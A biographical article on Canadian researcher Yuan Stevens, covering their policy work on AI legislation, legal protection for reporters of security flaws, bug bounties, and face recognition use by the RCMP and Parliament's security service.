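# Yuan Stevens: career and work in Canadian technology policy

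## Legal training, research posts and the Cybersecure Policy Exchange

Yuan Stevens is a Canadian legal and policy researcher who writes about privacy, computer security and the regulation of artificial intelligence. Stevens matters to Canadian AI law mainly as one of six authors who, in November 2022, criticised the first AI bill a Canadian government had put before Parliament. In *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) objected that the bill left enforcement to a minister's appointee and did not cover government bodies. The Samuelson-Glushko Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a legal clinic at the University of Ottawa, later asked the government to fix both problems and cited the six authors in its *Planned Obsolescence*. Stevens had trained at CIPPIC by then, so the citation did not come from a wholly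 independent source. Most of Stevens's policy work has several authors, and who wrote which part is rarely on record.

That work repeatedly deals with two statutes and one failed bill. The Privacy Act governs how federal government institutions handle personal information. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) is the federal privacy law for the private sector. A federal police force and the company that sells it face recognition software are therefore subject to different laws.

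Bill C-27, which the government introduced on June 16, 2022, had three parts. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules, a new tribunal would have heard appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions under the CPPA, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have regulated AI systems. The bill did not become law. Kaur (2026), in *Our laws are a paper-thin shield against AI deepfakes targeted against you*, complained that the regulation Canada needed "was shelved, while the harmful tools proliferated."

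### Music, law and the first research posts

Stevens studied music education before law. According to *Yuan Y. Stevens*, a profile from Feminist Media Studio, a research group at Concordia University in Montréal, Stevens earned an honours degree in music education from Western University in 2011, a Bachelor of Education from the University of Toronto in 2013, and a double law degree from McGill University in 2017. The McGill programme covers both of Canada's legal traditions, the common law that most provinces use and the civil law of Quebec. That training was useful later, since one of Stevens's sole-authored articles concerns the right to one's image in Quebec.

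On their own site, *Researcher, Advisor, Writer*, Stevens dates their work on technology, law and policy to 2015, two years before their McGill degrees. The early student work listed in *Writing* includes episodes of the McGill Law Journal's podcast on "revenge porn" and privacy, and a 2016 episode with Doron Lurie on whistleblowing. That episode was called "See Something, Say Something", a title Stevens and co-authors used again five years later for a report on security flaws.

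Stevens held two early posts in Berlin, at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights and at the Centre for Internet and Human Rights. Data & Society's *Yuan Stevens* lists both without dates. Stevens was connected with the latter centre by 2016, the year of an article on surveillance at work that Stevens and Joanna Bronowicka wrote for it.

Stevens worked at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society while still a law student, and Feminist Media Studio traces their research on AI governance to that job, in 2017. During this period, Stevens and six others also used search and news data to estimate the effect of a day of protest over net neutrality. In September 2017, Stevens published an essay on AI, human rights and the rule of law, and the concern with legal rights in its title recurs in nearly everything they later wrote about AI.

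Stevens's interest in hackers goes back about as far. In a 2021 forum post, *New report on coordinated vulnerability disclosure in Canada*, Stevens mentioned earlier work with Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist at McGill who studies hackers. In 2017 the two joined six other people in a brief to the United States Supreme Court in *Nosal v. United States*, a computer-crime case. By 2018 Stevens was presenting research on the market for software flaws with Ryan Ellis of Northeastern University at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. This work led to a report on bug bounties, the payments that organisations offer to outsiders who report such flaws. Stevens has remained an affiliate of the institute.

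Stevens's post at Amnesty International in London is harder to date. Data & Society lists it, again without a date. Two biographies from around 2021 and 2022 mention Harvard but not Amnesty, so the post probably came later. This is weak evidence, because short biographies leave things out.

Before joining a think tank, Stevens also worked with researchers at the Université de Montréal. The university's International Centre for Comparative Criminology published *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Crime and Criminal Justice*, by Benoît Dupont, Stevens, Hannes Westermann and Michael Joyce, in 2019. In *Speaking*, Stevens lists related talks from the same period, including a 2018 panel on discrimination and AI in criminal justice and a 2019 talk with Westermann on crime and punishment in the age of AI. The report was Stevens's first substantial one on AI, and it appeared some years before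 Canada had a federal AI bill.

### The Cybersecure Policy Exchange

Stevens entered federal policy debates through a post at the Cybersecure Policy Exchange (CPX), a research initiative at Ryerson University in Toronto. The university's Leadership Lab and Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst founded CPX in 2020, and the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) sponsored it. The Leadership Lab was a think tank that worked on public policy and trained new leaders. Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst was the university's cybersecurity centre in Brampton. It ran training, helped start-ups and supported applied research.

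The bank had already agreed to help fund the Catalyst. In June 2019, according to RBC, it joined the university, the telecoms company Rogers, the City of Brampton and the federal development agency FedDev Ontario in announcing $30 million for the centre, including $5 million from RBC to support training.

CPX went public on July 9, 2020, with *Advancing a Cybersecure Canada* (Finlay, Bardeesy and Su, 2020), a report dated June that sets out an agenda and the results of a survey of 2,000 people. Its authors included the heads of both founding bodies, Charles Finlay of the Catalyst and Karim Bardeesy of the Leadership Lab. Stevens is not among its authors or contributors and seems to have joined CPX afterwards.

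The polling firm Pollara Strategic Insights ran the survey online from May 14 to 22, 2020, with adults living in Canada, and weighted the answers by region, gender and age to match the census. The headline was that 57% said they had been the victim of a cybercrime. In its launch release, *Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, Ryerson Leadership Lab & RBC Launch the Cybersecure Policy Exchange Agenda* (2020), CPX broke this down:

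- 31% had installed a virus or other malware by accident
- 28% had been through a data breach that exposed personal information
- 22% had had an online account hacked
- 13% had fallen for phishing, and 8% had installed ransomware

So "victim of a cybercrime" appears to include many incidents that most people would never report to the police. CPX also gave a margin of error of plus or minus two percentage points only "as a guideline", because that figure applies to a random sample of the same size, and an online survey is not necessarily random. These caveats matter little for the larger gaps, which sampling error could not plausibly explain. Only 15% trusted Facebook to keep their data secure, compared with 62% for the federal government and 73% for health care providers.

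CPX started with three subjects. For social media platforms, it asked what policy changes would make companies meet the privacy and security standards that Canadians expect. For the "internet of things", or physical devices that connect to the internet, it asked how government and industry should share responsibility for safety; 68% of those surveyed had at least one smart device at home. The third subject was biometrics, the measurement of bodies or behaviour to recognise people, with face recognition as the main example. Of those surveyed, 41% said they were uncomfortable with being filmed by video doorbells such as Amazon's Ring, and 15% wanted a ban on them.

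Although AI itself was not on the list, CPX came to it through face recognition, which is both a biometric technology and an AI system, and through Bill C-27, which covered both privacy and AI.

A bank that holds data on millions of customers has an interest in how strict privacy law becomes, so its funding could raise doubts about CPX's independence. CPX named its sponsors in its publications and promised "independent and objective findings". The content of the work is better evidence of independence than that promise, which proves little by itself. Tessono and colleagues wanted the Privacy Commissioner or an independent tribunal to have real enforcement powers, and stronger enforcement of private-sector rules would affect banks too.

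The Department of National Defence funded the study on reporting security flaws through its Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security research programme. Its authors went on to criticise the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, for being opaque about how it handles such flaws.

The institutions' names have since changed, which makes the reports confusing to look up. Ryerson is now Toronto Metropolitan University, a name CPX was using by August 2022 in its *Consultation on the National Cyber Security Strategy* (2022). The Leadership Lab is now the Dais, whose *Cybersecure Policy Exchange* page hosts the old reports. Stevens's list of works credits papers from 2021 to "The Dais, Toronto Metropolitan University", although neither name was in use then.

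### The policy lead's work and colleagues

A speaker's biography on GCwiki, a federal government wiki for staff, gives Stevens's full title as Policy Lead on Technology, Cybersecurity and Democracy at both the Leadership Lab and CPX. It also lists board seats at the Open Privacy Research Institute and Head & Hands, a youth organisation in Montréal.

The job combined research with a fair amount of persuasion. The largest project was on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a procedure in which someone who finds a security flaw reports it to the system's owner and the two agree when to make it public. *See Something, Say Something* (Stevens, Tran and colleagues, 2021) drew on two workshops with officials, academics, and security experts from industry and civil society. Stevens posted the report on a forum for people who work on vulnerability disclosure, said that they and their team had "spearheaded"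 it, and asked for criticism. Other work from 2021 included a study of how employers monitored remote workers during the pandemic, a subject Stevens had first written about in Berlin. The job also included talks to the Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal officials, and to the Ontario Bar Association.

Sam Andrey, the Leadership Lab's director of policy and research, is the colleague most often named alongside Stevens. Andrey and Stevens co-wrote the disclosure report, a later study of face recognition on Parliament Hill and the AIDA report. Stephanie Tran was a research and policy assistant at CPX in June 2021. civictech.ca's *Stephanie Tran* gives the later title of policy analyst and lists earlier work at Citizen Lab and Amnesty International Canada. Tran and Ryan Atkinson, a policy consultant, also co-wrote the disclosure report, and Tran and Stevens then presented its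 argument to general readers in a newspaper-style article.

Stevens and Sonja Solomun were connected through McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, where Stevens held a research fellowship while working for CPX and for which Solomun wrote. Their collaboration gave CPX a partner outside its own university. In 2021 they published an op-ed on face recognition in the *Ottawa Citizen* and sent the Office of the Privacy Commissioner recommendations for the Privacy Act. In June 2022 they wrote a brief to a House of Commons committee, with Julia Bugiel as third author.

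Christelle Tessono, the first author of the AIDA report, was then at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Tessono worked with the group because the report was a joint project of the Princeton centre, the McGill centre and CPX. The other two authors were Momin Malik and Supriya Dwivedi. All six stated that the views were their own, not their institutions', so it is safer to attribute the report's position to them than to CPX.

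### From policy lead to CIPPIC

Stevens was almost certainly no longer policy lead when the AIDA report came out under the CPX name. The disclosure report listed Stevens in the post in June 2021. Later that summer, Stevens and Tran were still writing from the Leadership Lab in *As cyberattacks skyrocket, Canada needs to work with – not hinder – cybersecurity experts*, which Canadian Underwriter (2021) reprinted on July 30.

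In September 2021 Stevens co-wrote a submission for CIPPIC, and by October they were publishing as a legal researcher there. University of Ottawa's *Yuan Stevens* lists them as an articling student at the clinic in 2021–2022, completing the supervised work that Ontario requires of new lawyers. Articling is normally full-time, so their post as policy lead most likely ended in August or September 2021, more than a year before the AIDA report, although the new byline doesn't strictly prove this.

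In the September submission, *Overhauling the Online Harms Proposal in Canada*, Stevens and Vivek Krishnamurthy asked the government to start again on its proposed rules for harmful online material, basing them on human rights. In October, Stevens told a wider audience that the proposed measures dealt almost exclusively with speech and that protecting both privacy and free expression would take an overhaul, according to the summary in J-Source's *Yuan Stevens*. A second CIPPIC submission from 2021, with Liwah Keller, addressed copyright, AI and connected devices.

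Stevens stayed on at Ottawa for a master's degree in law, concentrating in law and technology, under Florian Martin-Bariteau, and finished it in 2022. That year they were also a research fellow with the university's research chair in technology and society. The Centre for Law, Technology and Society gave Stevens its Impact Award. *Yuan Stevens*, a profile from the Canadian Institute for the Administration of Justice, describes the award as recognition for "thought leadership on cybersecurity and digital rights". Stevens had left CPX by the time of their 2022 publications but still wrote with its staff.

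### Health AI, an editorship and a new post in 2026

By 2024 Stevens was working on AI in medicine. The Centre of Genomics and Policy's *Yuan Stevens* gives Stevens's title at the McGill centre as Academic Associate. Stevens described the job as research on the ethical, legal and social effects of using AI, including generative AI, in health. Stevens worked mainly with Ma'n Zawati. The two published a paper in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2024 on software that helps doctors make decisions, and that September they gave a talk in Melbourne with Marc Fiume on generative AI and the sharing of genomic data. The last dated record of Stevens's time at McGill is a talk on regulating AI in Canadian health care, planned for Hong Kong in November 2024.

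Stevens also continued to write about privacy law, publishing an article that same year on why PIPEDA is so hard to enforce. Another piece from that year, an op-ed in *The Hill Times*, a newspaper that covers Parliament, urged Canada to get its AI law right from the start.

Stevens also became an editor at the academic journal *Data & Policy*, which Stevens's site incorrectly calls the "Data for Policy Journal". Cambridge University Press publishes the journal in association with Data for Policy, a conference series and community interest company. An older copy of the journal's *Editorial board* lists Stevens among the area editors for "Policy & Literacy for Data", one of six subject areas. Area editors handle manuscripts and provide reviews. A newer list no longer includes Stevens, so the editorship appears to be over, though neither list is dated.

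Stevens's most recent job is outside technology policy. Data & Society's profile now begins with the post of Senior Manager, External Relations, at the Children's Aid Foundation of Canada, a charity that raises money for young people in and from the child welfare system. Stevens has the same title in the foundation's *Why He Said Yes*, an interview with its new chief executive, Jeffrey Schiffer. He became chief executive on April 1, 2026, and this was his first interview in the role, so Stevens held the post by some point after that date. The McGill centre's undated profile still has the old title. The two jobs could overlap, but the profile is more likely out of date.

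## Legal protection for people who report security flaws

Stevens's largest project at CPX dealt with the legal risk in Canada of reporting a security flaw in a government computer system, because the person who reports it may be admitting to a crime.

Suppose a web developer is checking her own application on a federal website and notices that the page's address ends in a number. She changes the last digit, and a stranger's file opens. She wants this serious flaw fixed, but she has just looked at data she had no permission to see, and she can't explain the flaw without explaining how she found it.

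Someone who finds a security flaw in a government website could keep quiet and hope that nobody malicious finds it too. They could publish it, which might push the government to act but would also tell attackers where to look. They might be able to sell it, since criminals and governments buy some flaws. Or they could report it privately, and what happens then depends largely on whether the website's owner has a procedure for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

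### With a procedure and without one

A good procedure for reporting security flaws includes a contact address, the kinds of testing the owner permits and how long a reply should take. The owner confirms the flaw and writes, tests and installs a fix. The owner and the person who reported the flaw agree on when to tell the public, and the owner promises not to take legal action if that person has kept to the rules.

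Some federal sites have a procedure for reporting security flaws. In its *Security notice*, the Canadian Digital Service, a federal unit that builds online tools, invites reports about a list of domains that includes its notification and forms sites. Finders can stay anonymous, and the service commits to assessing every report. Under another version, *Security Notice*, finders must not modify data, look at "unnecessary or excessive amounts" of it, or expect payment. That limit on viewing data might allow a finder to look at one stranger's file, but would not allow a thousand. Finders must also not "break the law", but this rule does little to help the developer work out whether she has already broken it.

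Both notices are undated, and the list of domains is short. They are evidence that part of the federal government accepts such reports, but they don't indicate whether a government-wide policy exists or whether the criminal law has changed.

In 2021, most people who found security flaws had no such page to turn to. Stevens and colleagues found only one federal body that readily took security reports from outsiders, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). The centre asked for reports of "cyber incidents", which it defined as unauthorised attempts to get into a system or damage it, and told visitors to call the police about anything criminal. The developer would have had to report her discovery under a heading meant for attacks. In May 2021 the centre added a form with a box for "Vulnerability identified", but the box was for flaws found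 by "trusted parties". She would still have had to go through the "cyber incident" page to reach the form.

Stevens and colleagues also listed laws that security research could break, as they stood in 2021:

- Getting into a system without permission: section 342.1 of the Criminal Code, on unauthorised use of a computer, and possibly the sections on fraud, mischief or intercepting private communications
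- Having or using hacking tools: section 342.2 of the Code
- Impersonating someone, for example to test whether staff give away passwords: section 402.2, on identity theft and fraud
- Getting around encryption or another lock on a copyrighted work: section 41.1(1) of the Copyright Act

The developer's main worry is section 342.1. It applies only to someone who acts fraudulently and "without colour of right", and some courts have read the second phrase as excluding people whose honest but mistaken belief would justify the act. So she may well have a defence, but she could raise it only after prosecutors had charged her, and the prospect of a charge could be enough to keep her quiet.

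Other laws offer limited protection to outsiders who report security flaws. The Copyright Act has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but these don't protect against charges under the Criminal Code. Whistleblower laws generally protect employees and contractors who report a breach of the law to a senior officer or a particular agency. An outsider is not an employee or contractor, and a flaw in a website is often not a breach of any law.

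Stevens and colleagues do not describe any Canadian prosecution of someone who found a security flaw in good faith. They reasonably infer from the statutes and the centre's wording that the law discourages reporting, but they did not measure the effect.

### The Dutch and American models

For *See Something, Say Something*, Stevens and colleagues reviewed academic work, policies and legislation, and compared disclosure procedures across the G20 and in Spain, New Zealand, Latvia, the Netherlands and Singapore. Participants in their two workshops in early 2021 included staff of the Dutch and Latvian computer-emergency teams and a designer of the Pentagon's disclosure programme. Stevens, Tran and Atkinson also presented a peer-reviewed paper from the project at an engineering conference that year, under the same title with a question mark added.

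*Canada lags in coordinated disclosure of cybersecurity risks* (Sagan, 2021) covered the report's finding that 60% of G20 members had a clear process for reporting flaws in government systems and Canada did not. The figure counts governments that have a process, and a government can publish one without fixing many flaws. Most of the report's argument is based on a closer look at two countries.

The Dutch approach was shaped in large part by a court case. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University found that the chip in a new transit card relied on numbers that were meant to be random but were not. They could clone cards, travel free and enter government buildings that used the same chip. They told the manufacturer, NXP, and the Dutch government in March and planned to publish in October. NXP went to court in June to stop publication, and lost in July. The court held that the danger came from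 the chip's design, and that NXP's account of the likely harm was too general to justify limiting free expression.

In 2013 the Dutch government issued guidance for organisations and prosecutors. Under the prosecutors' policy, as they updated it in December 2020, they weigh three things:

- Motive: did the person act for a substantial public interest?
- Proportionality: did they go no further than necessary?
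- Subsidiarity: did they go to the right organisation before telling anyone else?

These tests matter even where an organisation has no disclosure policy. In 2020 Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found that Donald Trump's Twitter password was "MAGA2020!". Gevers changed no settings, posted nothing and tried to warn the campaign before going to the press. The prosecutor concluded that an exemption for public-interest research covered his actions. The web developer, who opened one file and wants to tell its owner, would have a good chance of meeting the same tests.

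The American approach relies more on permission. A directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) required federal agencies to have disclosure policies by March 2021, with exceptions for national security systems and some military and intelligence ones. In its policy, each agency must name the systems that outsiders may test and promise not to pursue legal action against people who try in good faith to follow the rules. Stevens lists a comment on the directive that they sent to CISA in 2020, before the Canadian report, with Ryan Ellis and Katie Moussouris, a security executive who has set up bounty programmes for companies and governments.

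The American system gives clearer instructions to people who find security flaws, but much less protection to someone whose testing falls outside the policy. The Dutch tests depend on what the person did and why, so they are more useful to someone who finds a flaw by accident.

Legal protection doesn't ensure that the flaw gets fixed, though. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) describes what happened when researchers reported an email flaw to public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and compares the responses with Dutch policy. In over half the cases where the researchers told the organisation directly, it did not fix the problem, whether or not it had a disclosure policy. The study covered only one flaw, which all but one of the affected web hosts thought not worth fixing, so organisations may respond better to a flaw that seems more serious. This is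 still a poor result for the Netherlands, which Stevens and colleagues held up as a model.

### What the disclosure report asked Canada to do

The report's first recommendation was legal clarity. Parliament could amend section 342.1 to set out when good-faith research is not an offence, or the Attorney General could direct federal prosecutors to apply the three Dutch tests. A December 2018 directive set a precedent by limiting when federal prosecutors may pursue people for not disclosing that they have HIV.

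Stevens and colleagues don't choose between the directive and the amendment. A directive wouldn't need a vote in Parliament. It would apply in the territories, but in a province only if the attorney general there adopted it. Since nearly all Canadians live in a province, the amendment looks like the stronger option.

They also wanted federal agencies to adopt disclosure procedures, starting with a pilot. Almost anyone should be able to report a flaw, anonymously if they like. The agency should explain how it checks reports, set rules and deadlines for both sides, credit finders who want credit, and tell the public about the flaw once a fix is available. Starting with a pilot is sensible because an agency that invites reports it can't handle will frustrate the people who send them, and some of them will then publish the flaws.

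In their last recommendation, Stevens and colleagues asked the government to promise to fix whatever flaws outsiders reported and to keep those reports out of CSE's "equities management" framework. CSE uses the framework to decide whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for its own use in spying. The published principles exempt flaws that are "public knowledge" but not those that CSE has "otherwise obtained", and a private report from an outsider could fall under either description. CSE would have little use for a flaw in one federal website, but it could have more use for one in software that foreign governments also run.

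They supported this with the example of WannaCry. The US National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years instead of telling Microsoft. An anonymous group then released the agency's tools, and attackers used one of them to infect over 200,000 computers, at an estimated cost of $4 billion. This is a good argument against keeping flaws secret, but the recommendation covers only flaws that outsiders report. CSE could still keep secret the ones it finds itself, so WannaCry supports a bigger reform than the one they proposed.

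### Who gets paid for finding bugs

Disclosure procedures often offer people who report flaws only thanks, or perhaps a T-shirt. The Dutch cybersecurity centre offered rewards of at most €300. Bug bounties offer more money, and *Bounty Everything* (2022), by Ellis and Stevens, examines what happens when people try to make a living from them.

The evidence came from 42 interviews that the two conducted between 2019 and 2021 with hackers and other people involved in bounty programmes. *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, a later report on open-source software by Ellis and Bollampalli, uses those interviews again and restates many of the findings. Because Ellis worked on both reports, the second helps explain the first but does not independently confirm it.

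Netscape started the first widely known bounty programme in the 1990s, partly to stop researchers from announcing flaws in its browser to the press. The market grew quickly after the platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne appeared in 2011 and 2012. A company that uses a platform decides which systems hackers may test and how much to pay for each type of flaw. The platform recruits hackers, may sort incoming reports, and takes a fee or commission. Hackers get paid for valid reports that follow the rules, but usually earn nothing if someone else has already reported the flaw.

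There is a decent case for bounty programmes. They pay only for results, while a company that hires a firm to test its security pays the same whether the testers find two flaws or a dozen. Many of the hackers Ellis and Stevens interviewed liked bounty work because they could choose their hours, get a start in a competitive field and, in countries with lower wages, earn good money by local standards. The public may gain too, since software companies rarely bear the full cost of their insecure products.

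The hacker carries most of the risk and isn't paid for time spent finding nothing. The company or platform decides whether a report counts, and a hacker who disagrees has few ways to appeal. Ellis and Stevens described this as piecework, without the job security of a company's own security staff. They warned that a badly designed programme "uses a global pool of insecure workers to prop up a business model" that depends on shipping unfinished software.

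Payments are smaller than the headlines suggest. By HackerOne's figures, hackers have earned over $300 million from more than 400,000 valid reports, or roughly $750 per report. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* put the usual payment in 2022 closer to $250, although HackerOne's co-founder told the magazine that medium-severity flaws averaged around $500 and that payments were rising. None of these figures accounts for unpaid hours, which are Ellis and Stevens's main complaint.

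It's also unclear how many people depend on the money. Bugcrowd reports that over 60% of its hackers see bounties as a full-time occupation. Matt Tait, a security researcher, told Popular Science that he had never heard of anyone in the field leaving a job to hunt bounties for the money. Tait was talking about Western countries, and many bounty hunters live in places such as India and Nepal, so both could be right. Forty-two interviews can show how this work goes wrong for people but not how often. Other researchers have still built on the criticism. *The platformization of cybersecurity* cites Ellis and Stevens on how platforms turn hackers into gig workers, then examines the extra coordination work that the platforms create.

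Companies can lose out as well. Moussouris, whom Ellis and Stevens interviewed, complains of "beg bounties", where people send many weak reports and hope that one pays. A company that has not learned to write secure software may also fix reported flaws one at a time and never address their cause. Ellis and Stevens argue that bounties work best as an extra layer for organisations that already have good security practices.

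This fits the disclosure report's advice to start small. Stevens and colleagues praised the US Department of Defense for widening its programme gradually, but Moussouris, who advised on its first bounty scheme in 2016, told Popular Science that the department had gone straight to cash rewards against her advice. That scheme produced 138 reports for $75,000, and the Pentagon called it a success. The disclosure report left payment optional. Stevens and colleagues thought that paying might keep flaws from being sold to worse buyers, but they worried about labour rights if governments came to rely on a scattered outside workforce.

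### From security flaws to algorithmic harms

In 2022 Stevens and Ellis spoke with two others at Columbia University on a panel called "From Vulnerability Discovery to Algorithmic Harms Redress". According to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, which hosted the event, the panel launched two reports: *Bounty Everything*, and one by Josh Kenway and Camille François for the Algorithmic Justice League on whether bounties could help people find and report harm from algorithms, such as bias. Kenway had also taken part in the workshops for the Canadian disclosure report.

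Ellis had been interested in the idea for some time. Data & Society's *Bug Bounties and Beyond* (2018) advertised a session in which his research would lead into a discussion of similar schemes for social media platforms. The detailed proposal came from the Algorithmic Justice League. Smith (2022), in *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms*, lists five authors for the full report, and neither Ellis nor Stevens is among them. One of the report's recommendations, more protection for outsiders who look for flaws in other people's systems, is close to what Stevens and colleagues had asked of Canada.

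## Control over one's face and likeness: face recognition and deepfakes

People can lose control of their faces when a machine identifies them from a photograph, or when someone uses a machine to make pictures of them doing things they never did. Stevens has written about both, mostly with co-authors on face recognition and mostly alone on deepfakes. The main legal issue with face recognition is what police and companies may collect, while with deepfakes it is what victims can do once a fake is already online.

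### Clearview AI and the RCMP

Face recognition software reduces a face to a template, which is a set of measurements such as the distances between the eyes, mouth and chin. It reports a match when the calculated similarity between two templates passes a threshold. Stevens, Qarri and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Technology for the Protection of Canada’s Parliamentary Precinct*, distinguish two uses of the software. One-to-one matching checks whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. One-to-many matching compares an unknown face with a database to identify the person.

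False matches are more likely when the software searches a database than when it unlocks a phone. Suppose it confuses two strangers once in every million comparisons. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, so the risk is negligible. Searching three billion photographs takes three billion comparisons and would produce about 3,000 false matches. Real systems usually show only the closest few candidates, but some photographs will always be the closest, even if the person the police want isn't in the database.

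*Public consultation on the Privacy Act*, a submission by Stevens and Solomun (2021), opens with the story of Robert Williams. Michigan police compared blurry footage of a shoplifter with millions of mugshots and driver's licence photos. Williams was among the six closest matches, and a consultant working for the shop picked him out. Detroit police held him for 30 hours. Two weeks later, the prosecutor moved to drop the case.

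One-to-one matching can also cause harm. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a House of Commons committee contrasted phone unlocking with the Liberal Party's use of one-to-one matching in its nomination votes, where a faulty match could interfere with someone's vote.

The main Canadian case of one-to-many searches involves Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017 that copied more than three billion pictures of faces from websites and let its customers search them. *Weak Privacy, Weak Procurement* (Stevens and Brandusescu, 2021) reports that more than 30 Canadian police departments used free trials, and that the public learned of this only in January 2020. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, bought a contract. Clearview stopped offering the service in Canada in July 2020, after privacy commissioners began to investigate.

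In February 2021 the commissioners concluded that Clearview had broken PIPEDA by collecting the pictures without consent and for inappropriate purposes. Although people had posted the pictures publicly, PIPEDA's exemption for "publicly available" information did not apply, because it covers only the sources listed in the regulations. In June the federal commissioner concluded that the RCMP had broken section 4 of the Privacy Act by obtaining personal information that Clearview had collected illegally.

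Biometric Update's *Time to talk specifics of new facial recognition legislation* reported that the RCMP disputed this second finding but agreed to make changes. The RCMP's position had some basis, since section 4 requires that the information relate directly to a programme or activity of the institution and does not mention how a supplier obtained it. The commissioner inferred a duty to check this. Amending the section would settle the point better than further argument about what it implies.

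The RCMP had defended its use of the software as a way to find and rescue sexually abused children, which is about as strong a case for face recognition as there is. But only 6% of its 521 searches were linked to identifying such victims, and the force could not account for 85%. Those roughly 440 searches may all have had decent reasons, but nobody can check, and the RCMP can hardly show that they were necessary without knowing why it made them.

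### Two proposals from 2021

Stevens and Solomun wrote their submission in February 2021 for a Department of Justice consultation on the Privacy Act. Stevens's list of works names the Privacy Commissioner as the recipient, but the department ran the consultation and published the submission. They began by pointing out that the Act did not mention biometric information, so a face had no more protection than a postal address, and that the government had said it was not considering special categories of information.

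They asked Parliament to name biometric and facial information in the Act, and to presume that federal institutions may not use faces to identify people. An institution could overcome the presumption by giving notice and then either getting valid consent or pointing to a law that explicitly allows the practice. Some laws already did, such as passport regulations that let the government turn an applicant's photograph into a template to verify identity.

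The argument relies on an analogy between face recognition and intrusions on the body. The Criminal Code requires police to get a warrant before they take bodily substances for DNA analysis, and the Supreme Court has called a bodily intrusion the "ultimate invasion of personal dignity and privacy". Face recognition involves no physical contact, but Stevens and Solomun point out that this makes it easier to abuse, because police can collect faces from a distance, in bulk, without anyone noticing. That is a good reason for a rule about faces, even if taking a photograph is a much smaller intrusion than taking blood.

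They also wanted institutions to keep templates instead of pictures where possible, to encrypt them and to store them in Canada. A US border agency's pilot program had exposed 184,000 images, at least 19 of which reached the dark web. Finally, they proposed a federal moratorium until proper rules were in place. Their summary applies it to "new and expanded uses", but the full recommendation also includes current ones, so it is unclear whether an agency that already runs such a system would have to stop using it.

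Stevens and Ana Brandusescu, who studies how governments buy AI, examined how police had secretly acquired face recognition software. Borrowing a term from computer security, they described the purchasing rules and the lack of biometric rules as two "vulnerabilities" that a company could exploit.

Disclosure rules that depend on price work badly for cheap software, even when it is powerful. The federal government publishes contracts worth more than $10,000, so the RCMP's $5,000 contract with Clearview never appeared. The other forces had only free trials, which left no contracts to publish. Clearview could charge as little as $2,000 a year, while most rivals asked for six figures.

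This is the most original point in the face recognition work, and it holds even for readers who want police to have the technology. Stevens and Brandusescu themselves note that Toronto police used face recognition to identify three men who later received life sentences for murder. That force also disclosed a $451,000 award to its supplier, NEC, at a public meeting, so publishing the purchase does not seem to have stopped the tool from working. Their suggestion that police and companies use public safety as a "pretext" is less convincing, since the Toronto murders were real.

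### Parliament Hill

The Parliamentary Protective Service, which guards Parliament, commissioned and paid for the third work, a study of whether it could lawfully use face recognition. Stevens, Ana Qarri, Sam Andrey and Joe Masoodi interviewed 15 of the Service's staff and 17 outside experts, and published their findings in April 2022.

The service had reason to ask about face recognition. In October 2014 a gunman killed a soldier on ceremonial guard and got into Parliament's main building, and Parliament created the service the following year. Face recognition might identify a known threat at the gate, speed up entry for members, and spare guards from memorising hundreds of faces.

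Stevens and co-authors put the idea through the Privacy Commissioner's four-part test, taking as their main example a system that scans every visitor:

- Necessity: is there a specific, pressing need, with evidence for it? A general wish for public safety is not enough.
- Effectiveness: will the system meet that need reliably?
- Minimal impairment: would something less intrusive do, such as guards with a watchlist?
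- Proportionality: is the benefit worth the loss of privacy?

They doubted that such a system would pass. Many people come to the Hill to protest, and a record of faces and dates could show which causes someone supports. They were less concerned about one-to-one checks at indoor entrances for members and staff who opted in, provided the system immediately discarded the images.

Parliamentary privilege, the set of powers and immunities that lets Parliament work without interference from the government or the courts, complicates the legal question. The Privacy Act does not apply to the protective service because the service belongs to the legislative branch, and privilege might also shield its cameras from a challenge under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. But privilege also protects members, so a false match that kept a member from a vote could breach it, as could sharing members' movements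 with the RCMP, which answers to the government. A parliamentary researcher had already counted seven occasions when security measures that did not use face recognition delayed members.

As evidence of bias, three of the four works quote an error rate of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. That figure comes from tests of software that guesses whether a face is male or female, not whose face it is. A more relevant study, by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found many programs 10 to 100 times more likely to make a false match for Black or East Asian faces than for white ones. That ratio doesn't give the absolute risk, which could be small for a single comparison and large for a search of millions of faces.

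Comparing face recognition with human guards is also harder than Stevens and co-authors suggest. The study's examples of racial profiling on the Hill, including an Inuk member who said guards regularly stopped her, involved people, not software. Face recognition could make profiling worse by doing it faster and to more people, but guards with a watchlist, the alternative the study mentions, are also prone to bias.

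The service told Global News that it did not use face recognition and did not intend to introduce it. Unlike the RCMP, it had asked before buying anything.

### The 2022 brief and the committee's answer

In June 2022 Solomun, Stevens and Julia Bugiel presented these arguments to the House of Commons ethics committee in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Study on the Use and Impact of Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). Its biographical note lists Stevens as policy lead at CPX. Either the note was out of date or Stevens kept that post after moving to CIPPIC in 2021.

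The brief extended the 2021 proposals to private companies. It proposed a temporary moratorium for the public sector and a permanent limit, in both federal privacy laws, on using algorithms to identify people by their faces. Christelle Tessono, later a co-author of the AIDA report, went further in a separate brief, asking for a ban on police use of face recognition.

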